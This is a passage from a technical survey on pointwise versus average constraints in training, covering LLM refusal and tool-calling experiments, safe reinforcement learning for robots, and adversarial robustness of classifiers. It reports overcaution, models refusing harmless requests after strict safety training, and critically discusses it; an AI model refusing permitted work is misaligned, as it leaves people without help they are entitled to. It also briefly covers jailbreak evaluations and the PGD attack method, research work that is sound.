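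Larger fixed penalties did reduce the large violations in the paper's detailed results, although the paper also states that they don't. CVaR fell from 224 to 21 as the penalty weight rose from 0.1 to 10. The largest penalty was still a poor choice, since the passages chosen with it were almost as long as those chosen for relevance alone and the ranking was much worse.

### Tool calling: a more even spread of errors

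A model with access to tools, such as a weather service, can call a tool, ask the user for missing information, admit that it can't help, or answer directly. In this test a direct answer is always wrong, because the model would have to make up the information. The training data had 4,500 examples where the model should call a tool, 3,000 where it should ask a follow-up question, and 3,000 where it should admit that it can't help.

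For each example, the constraints keep the probability of the right response above one threshold and the probabilities of the wrong responses below another. Many preference-training methods, including DPO, control only the gap between the log-probabilities of the right and wrong responses. If the log-probability of the right response falls from −2 to −5 while that of a wrong one falls from −4 to −12, the gap grows from 2 to 7, which counts as an improvement even though the right response has become less likely. A separate minimum for the right response's probability prevents this.

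The next table gives F1 scores, which combine how often the model catches cases of each type with how often it is right when it picks that type. CPO is a preference-training method that also rewards a high probability for the preferred response.

| Model and method | Tool call | Follow-up question | Unable to answer | Mean of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, before | 57.3 | 8.3 | 8.5 | 24.7 |
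| CPO | 80.8 | 72.9 | 86.7 | 80.1 |
| Average constraint | 77.1 | 60.2 | 87.1 | 74.8 |
| Pointwise | 79.3 | 77.2 | 79.1 | 78.5 |
| Relaxed pointwise | 79.6 | 76.9 | 80.0 | 78.8 |
| xLAM-2-1B, before | 57.2 | 11.2 | 12.1 | 26.8 |
| Average constraint | 84.1 | 75.8 | 86.2 | 82.0 |
| Pointwise | 83.6 | 80.9 | 86.1 | 83.5 |
| Relaxed pointwise | 84.0 | 81.1 | 86.4 | 83.8 |

On Llama, pointwise constraints scored 17 points higher than the average constraint in the weakest category and 8 points lower in the strongest. The 17-point gain is uncertain because the average constraint's score for follow-up questions varied by 12 points between runs. CPO had a higher mean than either pointwise version.

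The xLAM results are more convincing. Scores on follow-up questions rose by about 5 points, scores in the other categories hardly changed, and all the scores varied little between runs. Hounie and colleagues also chose the settings on Llama and reused them for xLAM.

### Refusing harmful requests

The safety experiment started from a 7-billion-parameter Llama model that followed instructions and never refused. The researchers trained it to refuse about 12,000 harmful prompts and to stay close to its original behavior on ordinary ones. They measured helpfulness by how often GPT-5.1 preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's, corrected for length, so 50% means no loss. They used a separate cost model to classify whether answers to a second set of prompts were harmless.

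| Method | KL divergence from the original | Win rate | Refused harmful prompts | Harmless answers, second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0 | 50.0% | 0% | 29.9% |
| SafeDPO, margin 10 | 2.69 | 15.7% | 74.7% | 78.6% |
| Average constraint, loose | 0.34 | 49.6% | 39.7% | 56.8% |
| Average constraint, medium | 0.41 | 44.2% | 70.0% | 88.0% |
| Average constraint, strict | 0.17 | 41.2% | 100% | 96.4% |
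| Pointwise | 0.15 | 45.0% | 99.8% | 96.6% |
| Relaxed, price 20 | 0.10 | 46.8% | 73.0% | 76.6% |
| Relaxed, price 10 | 0.09 | 48.4% | 49.3% | 61.2% |
| Relaxed, price 5 | 0.09 | 49.9% | 21.0% | 45.8% |

The models trained with the strict average constraint and with the pointwise constraints were about equally safe, so the advantage of the pointwise version is its win rate, which was 3.8 points higher. The paper gives no margin of error for the win rates.

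A second table in the same paper lists different results for the strict average run, with a KL divergence of 5 instead of 0.17 and 78% harmless answers, plus or minus 30, instead of 96.4%. Hounie and colleagues attribute the run's lower win rate to its larger divergence. This explanation makes sense if the divergence is 5, but not if it is 0.17, which is almost the same as for the pointwise run.

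The comparison of tails is also less fair than it looks. The average-constraint run with a CVaR of 0.31 has nearly the same KL divergence as the loose run, so the two are probably the same run. If so, the comparison is between a model that refuses 40% of harmful prompts and one that refuses almost all of them.

Relaxing the constraints recovered helpfulness but made the model much less safe. With a quadratic penalty on slack, every constraint with a positive multiplier is loosened, not just those for a few outliers. Relaxation also had no clear advantage over average constraints. At a refusal rate of about 70%, the relaxed model had a higher win rate than the model trained with average constraints (46.8% against 44.2%) but gave fewer harmless answers on the second set of prompts (76.6% against 88.0%).

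The harmful prompts don't test rare inputs well. They came in equal numbers from the three most frequent of the source dataset's 14 categories: violence, financial and property crime, and privacy violations. Hounie and colleagues also kept only examples on which all annotators agreed, which probably removed many borderline cases. They switched to this dataset after the results of a run on another one didn't generalize to test prompts.

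An answer counted as a refusal if it opened with one of four phrases, such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". This measure would wrongly include an answer that apologized and then gave the harmful instructions, and would miss a refusal in different words. The training also taught standard refusals, so the measure favors models that learned the wording. The harmlessness scores on the second set are a useful check, and they support the finding that both strict methods made the model much safer.

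All the language models in the three tasks had 7 billion parameters or fewer. The experiments don't show how pointwise constraints would affect the much larger models behind commercial assistants.

### Is enforcement on every prompt brittle?

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) deliberately keep the average constraint in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*. They argue that enforcing safety on each sample would mean controlling the worst case over all possible responses, "leading to brittle max-violation optimization". Training would then focus on whichever response currently looks worst.

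Their alternative replaces the adaptive multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only when the average cost exceeds its limit. They prove, by essentially the same argument given above for RePO, that a large enough penalty keeps the average violation as small as the developer likes. The same paper criticizes Safe RLHF for guaranteeing safety only on average, because protection against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) needs guarantees for each case, but the new penalty doesn't provide those either.

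The objection is strongest against a literal requirement on every possible response, because a language model gives at least a tiny probability to almost any text, including harmful answers. Hounie and colleagues avoid this problem by constraining the probability of one standard refusal for each prompt, which the software can calculate directly. Separate multipliers don't put all the weight on the single worst example, and relaxation limits how large each multiplier can grow. However, constraining the refusal probability is a weaker requirement, since a model that refuses with a probability of 95% can still give a harmful answer the rest of the time.

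Pandit and colleagues report large improvements over Safe RLHF. On 120 new jailbreak prompts, their model gave 106 safe answers and Safe RLHF gave 22. In 1,172 comparisons, people judged its answers more harmless 677 times and less harmless 455 times, with 40 ties. The method also uses a new cost model, so these results don't show that the fixed penalty is better than an adaptive multiplier. The comparison did not include pointwise constraints, so it provides no evidence about them.

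### Errors in the learned cost

Brittleness matters more when a learned model assigns the costs, because the answer with the highest cost may be one the model scored wrongly. In an example from Pandit and colleagues, a novelist asks how a character could pick a lock and is told that it can't be done realistically without a lockpick, so the character should call a locksmith or wait. The Safe RLHF cost model rated this harmless reply as unsafe, apparently because of its vocabulary.

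They blame part of the problem on training with comparisons. When annotators compare two safe answers, they still have to mark one as more harmful, and the cost model learns to give that answer a higher cost. Five answers to one prompt yield ten such comparisons but only five labels of "safe" or "unsafe", so the comparisons can outweigh the labels and push a safe answer's cost above zero. The new cost model learns only from the labels.

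In a test on 1,000 answers from Safe RLHF, the old cost model rated only 94 as safe, and human reviewers agreed on 86 of them. The new model rated 786 as safe, and the reviewers agreed on 714. The size of the old model's error is uncertain, however, because when Peng and colleagues used the Safe RLHF cost model, it rated 90.6% of Safe RLHF's answers as safe. The prompts were different, but the gap is so large that the two teams may also have used different cutoffs.

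Such errors matter more under pointwise constraints than under an average constraint, where false alarms and missed harms partly cancel out. With a separate multiplier for each prompt, a false alarm acts like a wrong label and gains weight until the model changes a good answer. A harmful answer that the cost model misses gets no weight. Reviewers who check the prompts with the largest multipliers should therefore also check a sample of those whose multipliers are zero.

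### Refusing too much

Strict safety training can make a model refuse harmless requests, even when the cost model is accurate. In *SafeDPO*, Kim, Kim and colleagues turn a strict safety constraint into a form of DPO that always ranks safe answers above unsafe ones. They report almost 100% safety, but a more conservative model. Hounie and colleagues got much worse results from the same method, with at most 78.6% harmless answers and a win rate of 15.7%, so the method may not have suited their data or settings.

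A second constraint can limit refusals on safe prompts, as in the refusal experiment. But the safe prompts in that experiment were ordinary instructions, which are easy to tell apart from requests for help with a crime. Harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen computer program, are more difficult. If the model can't distinguish such a question from a harmful one, it can't satisfy both constraints, and both multipliers keep growing.

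*Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) prioritizes safety on harmful prompts. On harmless ones, the reward also depends on usefulness and honesty, and it uses the minimum of the scores rather than their average. An answer that scores 1 for safety and 0.2 for usefulness has an average of 0.6 but a minimum of 0.2, so a needless refusal can't earn a high reward just by being safe. The method penalizes drift from the original model only on harmless prompts, so the model is free to change its behavior on harmful ones.

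## Agents that act over time: limits on every step and limits on total cost

A language model that refuses a harmful request meets its requirement in a single answer, but a walking robot or a self-driving car makes many decisions in a row, and each one affects the situations it faces next. In reinforcement learning, such a system is called an agent. It tries actions and receives a numerical reward after each one. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that picks an action in each state, to maximize the expected total reward.

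The usual way to add a safety requirement is a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). Each step has a cost as well as a reward, and the expected total cost of a run must stay within a budget $d$:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big] \le d$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, and $r_t$ and $c_t$ are the reward and the cost at step $t$. The discount factor $\gamma$ is at most 1 and makes later steps count for less.

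### Within the budget on average

Safety-Gymnasium, a collection of simulated robot tasks, includes some that reward a robot for moving fast but set a speed limit. A run lasts 1,000 steps, each step above the limit adds 1 to the run's cost, and researchers often use a budget of 25 for the average cost per run. A policy can meet this budget by speeding for 25 steps in every run, or by speeding at every step of one run in 40 and never in the others.

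A limit on total cost also does not separately limit how bad any single step can be. Suppose the cost is the force with which a robot arm touches a person, and the limit on the total is 10. The arm stays within the limit whether it makes 100 touches of 0.1 or strikes the person once with a force of 10.

### Stricter limits

Let $h(s)$ be positive if state $s$ is unsafe and zero or negative if it is safe. For now, every unsafe state has a cost of 1, every safe state has a cost of 0, and there is no discounting.

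| Limit on | In symbols | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total cost | $\mathbb{E}[\sum_t c_t] \le d$ | Very costly runs, if they are rare enough |
| Total cost of each run | $\sum_t c_t \le d$ in almost every run | Up to $d$ unsafe steps in every run |
| Probability of an unsafe run | $\Pr(h(s_t) \le 0 \text{ for all } t) \ge 1-\delta$ | Any number of unsafe steps in a share $\delta$ of runs |
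| Every state visited | $h(s_t) \le 0$ for all $t$ in almost every run | No unsafe steps, except with probability zero |

The limit on every state implies the other three, and the limit on each run implies the limit on expected cost with the same $d$. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) explains that a limit on expected cost can also imply the probability limit if the budget is small enough. The chance that a run contains an unsafe step can't exceed the average number of unsafe steps per run, so a budget of $\delta$ keeps that chance at or below $\delta$. For $\delta = 5\%$, that means an average of 0.05 unsafe steps per run instead of 25. The probability limit doesn't imply this limit on expected cost. If 1% of runs are unsafe for all 1,000 steps and the rest are safe, the probability limit of 5% holds, but the average is 10 unsafe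 steps per run.

When costs vary in size, a developer may allow each step a small cost of up to $D$. The discounted total is then at most $D(1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots) = D/(1-\gamma)$, so the limit on every step implies the limit on the total if

$$D \le (1-\gamma)\,d$$

In *MDPO*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026) derive this condition for robot hands. With their discount factor of 0.998 and budget of 35, the step limit $D$ would have to be at most 0.07. They set it to 1, which would allow a total of up to 500, so they needed both limits. In two of their simulated tasks, a version with only the total limit kept the total cost down but broke the step limit more often than the full method did. A version with only the step limit learned more slowly and less steadily.

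To train on the step limit, Zhou and colleagues turn it into a limit on a total. The agent tracks its largest cost so far and adds to the total only the amount by which a new cost exceeds it. Costs of 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.9 add 0.2, 0.3, 0 and 0.4, which sum to the maximum, 0.9. Their formula limits this maximum only on average over runs, so a few runs could still be much worse. In practice, the method adjusts its safety weight using the 95th percentile of the runs' maximum costs, which is more sensitive to bad runs than the average.

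### Keeping each run within its budget

An agent can keep each run within its budget if it tracks how much of the budget is left. *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* (2026) cites earlier work that adds the remaining budget to the state, so that the policy can become more careful as the budget runs out.

*From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) applies the same idea to an agent that is already trained. A filter divides the remaining budget by the number of remaining steps and blocks any action that would cost more than the result. With a budget of 10 and 100 steps, the first action may cost at most 0.1. If the agent has used only 2 after 50 steps, the next action may cost up to $8/50 = 0.16$. No action can cost more than the remaining budget, so the limit holds in every run.

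Across four simulated driving tasks, the filter reduced the average collision rate from 0.082 to 0.007. The guarantee assumes that the filter predicts costs correctly and can always replace a blocked action with one whose cost is low enough. It also covers only the cost, which in these tasks measured closeness to other vehicles, and not collisions.

### A network that predicts multipliers

The natural way to enforce a limit on every state is to give each state its own multiplier, as with each training example earlier. Because a robot's position and speed vary continuously, it hardly ever visits exactly the same state twice, so a multiplier network takes any state as input and predicts its multiplier.

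Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, define $F(s)$ as the discounted number of unsafe steps that the current policy will take from state $s$ onwards. If $F(s) = 0$, the policy stays safe from there. Earlier methods used a network to output a multiplier for each state and adjusted its parameters directly to raise the multiplier where $F(s)$ was too high. Training tended to swing between unsafe and overly careful policies. Multipliers lag behind changes in the policy, and a network makes this worse because a change for one state also affects similar states. For example, raising the multiplier inside an obstacle can also raise it in the safe space around the obstacle. Once the agent stops visiting a dangerous area, the network may also lose the penalty it had learned there.

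Zhang and colleagues made two changes. They added the quadratic term of the augmented Lagrangian, which responds to a violation immediately. They also calculate a target for each multiplier and train the network to predict it:

$$\lambda_{\text{target}}(s) = \max\big(0,\; \lambda(s) + \rho\,F(s)\big)$$

With $\rho = 2$, a multiplier of 1 and $F(s) = 0.5$, the target is 2. Because $F(s)$ is never negative, the targets never fall below the current multipliers. In the experiments, the researchers relaxed the limit to $F(s) \le 0.1$, which lets multipliers fall again in safe areas but also allows, for example, a 10% chance of an unsafe step right away.

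They tested the method on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, in which simulated robots steer around obstacles, press buttons or move within speed limits. It had the best overall combination of reward and cost among eight methods. In the button tasks, a method with a single multiplier often broke the limit, while an earlier multiplier network was so cautious that it performed poorly. The new network's multipliers around obstacles rose as a robot sped up, which makes physical sense because a faster robot needs more distance to brake. The proof that the method converges assumes that the problem is convex in the policy, which is unlikely when the policy is a neural network.

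### Reachability: where safety is still possible

A car that brakes at 5 m/s² needs 10 meters to stop from 10 m/s and 40 meters from 20 m/s. If it is 20 meters from a wall, it is safe for the moment at either speed, but at 20 m/s it can no longer stop in time. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) therefore distinguishes states that are safe now from feasible states, where the policy will also remain safe.

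Reachability analysis finds the states from which at least one policy can stay safe. It calculates the worst future violation under the best possible policy:

$$V(s) = \min_\pi\, \max_{t \ge 0}\, h(s_t), \quad \text{starting from } s_0 = s$$

If $V(s) \le 0$, safety is still possible. An agent can learn $V$ from experience because the values of neighboring states are related. If action $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$, then

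$$V(s) = \max\Big(h(s),\; \min_a V(s')\Big)$$

In words, the worst violation is either the present one or the worst that follows the best available action.

*Safe Score Matching* (Li, Kim and Herbert, 2026) uses $V$ to switch between two aims. When the agent can still stay safe, it seeks reward using only actions that keep it able to do so. Otherwise, it tries to minimize the worst future violation. The method uses a diffusion policy, which generates actions by gradually removing noise, because such a policy can represent several distinct safe options. For example, an agent may be able to pass an obstacle safely on the left or the right, while the average of the two routes leads straight into it.

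The next table shows its results on two of the speed-limit tasks, averaged over five training runs. Cost is the number of unsafe steps in a 1,000-step run.

| Method | Limit on | Swimmer: reward | Swimmer: cost | HalfCheetah: reward | HalfCheetah: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAL | Expected total | 31 ± 7 | 27.9 ± 21.3 | 2,631 ± 107 | 28.3 ± 12.5 |
| ALGD | Expected total | 49 ± 4 | 6.5 ± 2.4 | 2,695 ± 99 | 42.0 ± 39.7 |
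| RAC | Every state | 75 ± 57 | 14.5 ± 28.4 | 5,014 ± 3,781 | 391.7 ± 536.3 |
| RESPO | Every state | 37 ± 1 | 8.4 ± 1.3 | 2,323 ± 323 | 8.4 ± 3.9 |
| Safe Score Matching | Every state | 45 ± 6 | 0.5 ± 0.4 | 2,754 ± 13 | 0.0 ± 0.1 |

CAL and ALGD had a budget of 25, so they were not required to reach zero. Still, Safe Score Matching almost eliminated unsafe steps with little or no loss of reward compared with them.

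RAC's results show that a strict limit in the formula doesn't guarantee a safe policy. In two of its five training runs on HalfCheetah, the learned multiplier fell to about zero, and the policy then broke the speed limit at almost every step. The other three runs must have had costs close to zero, so the average cost of 392 isn't close to the cost of any single run.

### Humanoid robots and drones

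Mestres and colleagues tested their method on a Unitree G1 humanoid robot and a small Crazyflie drone. At each update, the method starts with the policy change that PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, would make. If the estimates suggest that this change would break the safety constraint, the method uses a nearby change that would not.

The humanoid learned to walk without tilting too far, to squat with its base at least 0.4 meters above the ground, and to crawl with its head and base below 0.2 meters. The drone had to stay at least 0.1 meters away from obstacles, some of which flew towards it. In simulation, the method had far fewer unsafe runs than PPO and reached similar final rewards. In the squatting task, it was also safer than PPO with a single adaptive multiplier. PPO with a fixed penalty did about as well, but only with the right weight, which was hard to know in advance.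 The method's policies then worked on the real robots without further training.

Mestres and colleagues wanted to limit the probability that a run is ever unsafe, but training directly on this limit tended to stall, perhaps because each run then gives only a yes-or-no signal. They instead limited the expected cost, using the relation described above. That relation is exact only without discounting, and they used a discount factor of 0.99, so an unsafe step at the end of a 500-step humanoid run counts less than 1% as much as one at the start. They wanted at most 10% of runs to be unsafe, but with these settings their formula gives an upper limit of about 300%, which guarantees nothing. The evidence for safety therefore comes from the experiments, as they largely acknowledge by calling their guarantees loose.

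### When no policy is certain to be safe

Li et al. and Zhang et al. assume that an action in a given state always has the same result, but real environments are less predictable. If gusts of wind give a drone a 0.01% chance of crashing at each step whatever it does, about 5% of 500-step runs will end in a crash. No policy can then meet a limit on every state, so the multipliers would keep growing.

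A probability limit still makes sense here if $\delta$ is above 5%. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) calls perfect safety impractical and aims for a high probability that the whole run is safe. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) similarly extends reachability by identifying the states from which an agent can reach its goal and avoid hazards with at least a stated probability.

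Like any chance constraint, a probability limit does not account for how bad the exempted cases are, so after one violation it gives the agent no reason to avoid a second. The best action may also depend on what has happened earlier in the run, such as how much of a budget is left. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) therefore lets the policy use information about the run so far as well as the current state.

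### Violations during learning

An agent that learns by trial and error may have accidents before it becomes safe. Safe Score Matching had its highest costs in the first tenth of training on the speed-limit tasks. This doesn't matter much in a simulator, but it would on a real robot.

Mestres and colleagues prove that if training starts from a safe policy, then with high probability the constraint violation stays small throughout. How large the violation can get depends on the errors in the method's estimates, and part of it shrinks as the agent collects more runs per update. But the proof requires more runs for policies with more parameters, and the experiments used fewer than required.

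*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also proves that its method stays within the limit in every learning episode with high probability, though the limit is on expected cost. The paper notes that the safe policies may form separate regions. An agent that changes its policy only in safe steps might then never reach a better region. A developer can avoid new accidents altogether by training on recordings of earlier runs, as in *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), but the agent can't try actions that the recordings lack.

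### Over-caution

A robot that never moves would meet many safety limits, much as a chatbot that refuses everything would. Errors in the learned estimates can also make an agent too cautious, though less severely. Li and colleagues show that if the estimated safety value of an action is wrong by at most $\varepsilon$, requiring a safety margin of $\varepsilon$ prevents the agent from mistaking unsafe actions for safe ones. But nobody knows $\varepsilon$ for a trained network, and a large margin would rule out many safe actions. Li and colleagues used no margin in their experiments.

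It is also hard to predict how cautious a trained agent will be. Safe Score Matching judges whether safety is still possible in a state by checking a few candidate actions. In a test with a simulated quadrotor, checking more candidates made the agent more cautious, although it should have made it less cautious by making a safe action easier to find. Raising the number of candidates from 8 to 32 cut the share of runs with a violation from 2.2% to zero, but increased the average final distance from the target state from 0.32 to 0.45. This pattern disappeared when the researchers varied how far the candidates differed from the policy's own choice.

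## Robustness and invariance: requirements on every variation of an input

An agent has to stay safe at every step of a run. A classifier or chatbot may make only one decision per input, but the same input can appear in many versions. A photograph can be noisy or slightly rotated, and a person can word a question in many ways. A requirement can therefore average over inputs and over the variations of each input, and either average can hide failures.

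Suppose a model has these losses on two photographs, each in four versions:

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Version 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph A | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Photograph B | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.7 |

Data augmentation trains a model on randomly altered copies of its inputs, so it averages the loss over both inputs and alterations. Adversarial training uses only the altered copy with the highest loss for each input, but still averages over inputs. Let $\delta$ be a change to an input and $\Delta$ the set of changes to protect against.

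| Approach | In symbols | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Data augmentation | $\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_{\delta}\,[\ell(f_\theta(x+\delta), y)]$ | 0.3 |
| Adversarial training | $\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta} \ell(f_\theta(x+\delta), y)\big]$ | 0.9 |
| Pointwise constraint | $\max_{\delta\in\Delta} \ell(f_\theta(x+\delta), y) \le c$ for almost every $(x,y)$ | 1.7 (largest loss) |

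With a limit of 1, both averages are acceptable, but photograph B breaks the pointwise constraint.

### How adversarial training searches for the worst variation

On a training set, adversarial training solves

$$\min_\theta\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n\, \max_{\delta\in\Delta}\; \ell(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\, y_i)$$

For small color photographs, $\Delta$ often lets each color value change by at most 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255, which people hardly notice. A neural network has no simple formula for the inner maximum, so the software searches for it, usually by projected gradient descent (PGD):

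1. Start from the original input or a random point near it.
2. Calculate whether raising or lowering each color value would increase the loss.
3. Move every value a small step in the harmful direction, and pull back any value that has passed its limit.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several times, then adjust the model's parameters to lower the loss on the altered input.

Searching for the worst variation in ten steps makes training take roughly eleven times as much computation, and the search can still miss it. Rivas and Frank (2026), in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, trained income classifiers with a nominal limit of 0.3 on the change to each feature. But their training search took ten steps of 0.01, so it changed no feature by more than 0.1, as they acknowledge.

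A developer who wants to limit the loss on every photograph could combine this search with a separate multiplier for each photograph, updating each multiplier with the loss on the worst version found of its photograph.

### Large gaps between classes

In practice, the average over inputs hides large differences between them. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, trained networks on CIFAR-10, which has the same number of photographs in each of its ten classes. With adversarial training, the average error rate under attack was 56.4%, but the rate varied widely by class. The table shows error rates in percent for the two hardest and two easiest classes.

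| | Cat | Dog | Car | Ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, unaltered images | 11.3 | 10.0 | 1.8 | 3.5 |
| Adversarial training, unaltered images | 34.8 | 26.9 | 6.1 | 6.4 |
| Adversarial training, attacked images | 82.7 | 66.4 | 34.3 | 40.8 |

After ordinary training, the attack succeeded on every image in all four classes. Adversarial training therefore improved robustness much more for cars than for cats, and it reduced accuracy on unaltered images far more for cats. Rarity can't explain these differences, because the classes were the same size.

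Xu and colleagues explain this with two classes, one more spread out than the other. In a simplified version, each input is a single number. The easy class has mean −2 and standard deviation 1, and the hard class has mean 2 and standard deviation 2. An attacker can move any input by 1. The model separates the classes with a single cut-off.

| Training | Cut-off | Easy class, no attack | Hard class, no attack | Easy class, attacked | Hard class, attacked | Average, attacked |
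|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −0.34 | 4.8% | 12.1% | 25.5% | 25.1% | 25.3% |
| Adversarial | 0.24 | 1.3% | 18.9% | 10.8% | 35.2% | 23.0% |

The attack pushes the classes together, and the tightly packed easy class then has more inputs near the boundary. Moving the boundary away from the easy class therefore prevents more errors than it causes. Average performance under attack improves by about two points, while the hard class gets ten points worse.

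As a remedy, Xu and colleagues gave each class its own multipliers, which rise when the class's error exceeds the average by more than a set margin. Putting more weight on a class's vulnerability to attack increased its errors on unaltered images, so they also trained the weaker classes against larger changes. The combination lowered the worst class's error under attack from 82.7% to 69.5% and the average from 56.4% to 52.7%, but raised the average error on unaltered images from 15.5% to 17.0%. They aimed to keep every class's error no more than 5 points above the average for each of two kinds of error, but on test images the worst class still exceeded the average by about 9 and 10 points.

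Later remedies adjust the strength of the training attack for each class or train directly for the worst class, according to the survey in *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025). The gaps are still easy to find in published models. In *GF-Score*, Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026) audited 22 robust models, most of them several years old. They scored each class using a guaranteed lower bound on the size of the input change needed to alter the model's answer. Cats had the lowest score in 13 of the 17 CIFAR-10 models and dogs in the other four. Two of the five models for ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, scored zero on at least one class.

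Shah and colleagues also report that more robust models have larger gaps between classes. This is true if the gap is the difference between the best and worst class's scores, but a model with low scores on every class can't have a large gap. The CIFAR-10 model with the smallest gap (0.11) scores only 0.05 on its worst class, while the model with the largest gap (0.43) scores 0.22. On the paper's relative measure of inequality, the five CIFAR-10 models with the highest overall scores are also the five with the most equal scores across classes. For a requirement that every class must meet, the worst class's score matters more than either measure.

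The groups can also consist of people. Rivas and Frank's classifiers predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. With ordinary training, a simple linear model predicted an income above $50,000 more often for men than for women, by 19.0 percentage points, and an attack widened the gap to 23.9 points. Adversarial training almost stopped the attack from widening the gap, but the gap without an attack hardly changed, at 18.5 points.

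Rivas and Frank then added a limit on the gap in average predicted probabilities. At a middle setting, the gap under attack fell from 19.2 to 9.2 points, and balanced accuracy fell by 4.6 points. A small neural network gave similar results, but the limit unexpectedly reversed another gap. Among people who earned more than $50,000, the network had correctly identified men more often than women by 9.9 points, but with the limit it correctly identified women more often by 9.8 points.

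### Why robustness can cost accuracy

Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a problem in which this is unavoidable, even with unlimited data. The model must tell whether a label is $+1$ or $-1$ from two kinds of clue:

- One strong feature equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise.
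- Many weak features each equal the label times a small number $\eta$, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

Each of the 10,000 weak features, with $\eta = 0.03$, is nearly useless by itself. But averaging them shrinks the noise to 0.01, so the average has the right sign about 99.9% of the time. A model trained only for accuracy will rely on this average. An attacker who can shift every feature by 0.06 can turn an average of 0.03 into −0.03, and the model is then almost always wrong. The same shift hardly affects the strong feature, so a model that uses only that feature is right 95% of the time with or without an attack.

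No model can achieve both the highest accuracy on ordinary inputs and the highest accuracy under attack. To be 99% accurate, a model can be wrong on at most 1% of inputs. The strong feature is misleading on 5%, so the model must follow the weak features on at least four-fifths of those. When an attacker shifts the weak features of an ordinary input, the result looks exactly like one of these misleading cases, so the model follows the weak features just as often. It is therefore right on at most a fifth of the attacked inputs whose strong feature is correct, or 19% of all inputs. In general, if the strong feature is right with probability $p$ and the model's ordinary error rate is $e$, its accuracy under attack is at most $\frac{p}{1-p}\,e$.

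The construction assumes that no classifier is both highly accurate and robust. That seems doubtful for photographs, since people recognize a cat despite tiny changes to the pixels. Tsipras and colleagues reply that models may still get part of their accuracy from clues that people ignore. They also found that adversarial training can improve ordinary accuracy when training data are scarce, especially on handwritten digits.

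Later work has made the trade-off on photographs much milder, mostly by adding training data. In CIFAR-10 experiments in *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022), ordinary training reached 94.4% accuracy on unaltered images, while standard adversarial training reached 84.4% on unaltered images and 47.1% under attack. Researchers now add millions of artificial images generated by diffusion models. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports 92.4% accuracy on unaltered images and 67.3% under attack with such images, and 93.2% and 67.9% when the network also learned from the diffusion model's internal features.

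The best accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 is 74%, achieved with 300 million generated images and more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations, according to *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026). It cites a projection that reaching a plateau near 90% would take about $10^{30}$ operations, up to a billion times as many. Part of the gap to 100% may be impossible to close. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) notes that some attacked images also fool people, so the original label may no longer be right. A pointwise limit on every small change would then include some requirements that a model shouldn't meet.

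### Requiring most variations instead of all

Probabilistic robustness, the approach of Robey and colleagues, tolerates failures on a small share $\rho$ of the variations of each input. It draws the variations at random and counts an input as a failure only if the model gets more than that share wrong:

$$\min_\theta\; \Pr_{(x,y)}\Big[\Pr_{\delta}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta) \ne y\big) > \rho\Big]$$

This puts a chance constraint inside an average. If $\rho$ is 25% in the example at the start of this section, photograph B passes, because only one of its four versions has a large loss. This count is hard to train on directly, so the software minimizes CVaR over random variations of each input instead.

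The next table shows results on CIFAR-10 in percent. DALE is the adversarial training method that did best under attack.

| Training | Accuracy, unaltered images | Images classified correctly under at least 99% of random changes | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.4 | 79.2 | 1.3 |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 84.4 | 82.3 | 47.1 |
| Adversarial (DALE) | 84.8 | 82.9 | 50.0 |
| Probabilistic | 93.8 | 88.6 | 0.7 |

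The probabilistic method handled random changes best and kept almost all of the ordinary accuracy, but it gave no protection against an attacker. The high dimension of the inputs helps to explain this. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and a random change of fixed total size typically moves the image only about $1/\sqrt{3072}$, or 2%, of that distance in the most harmful direction, while an attacker can move it the full distance. In a related result for a simple classification problem, Robey and colleagues prove that the loss of accuracy from probabilistic robustness vanishes as the number of dimensions grows if $\rho$ is above zero, but not if $\rho$ is zero.

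The method therefore suits accidental variation, such as camera sensor noise, as long as the random changes in training resemble the real ones. It's the wrong choice when someone is looking for variations that violate the requirement.

### Limits on the difference between two predictions

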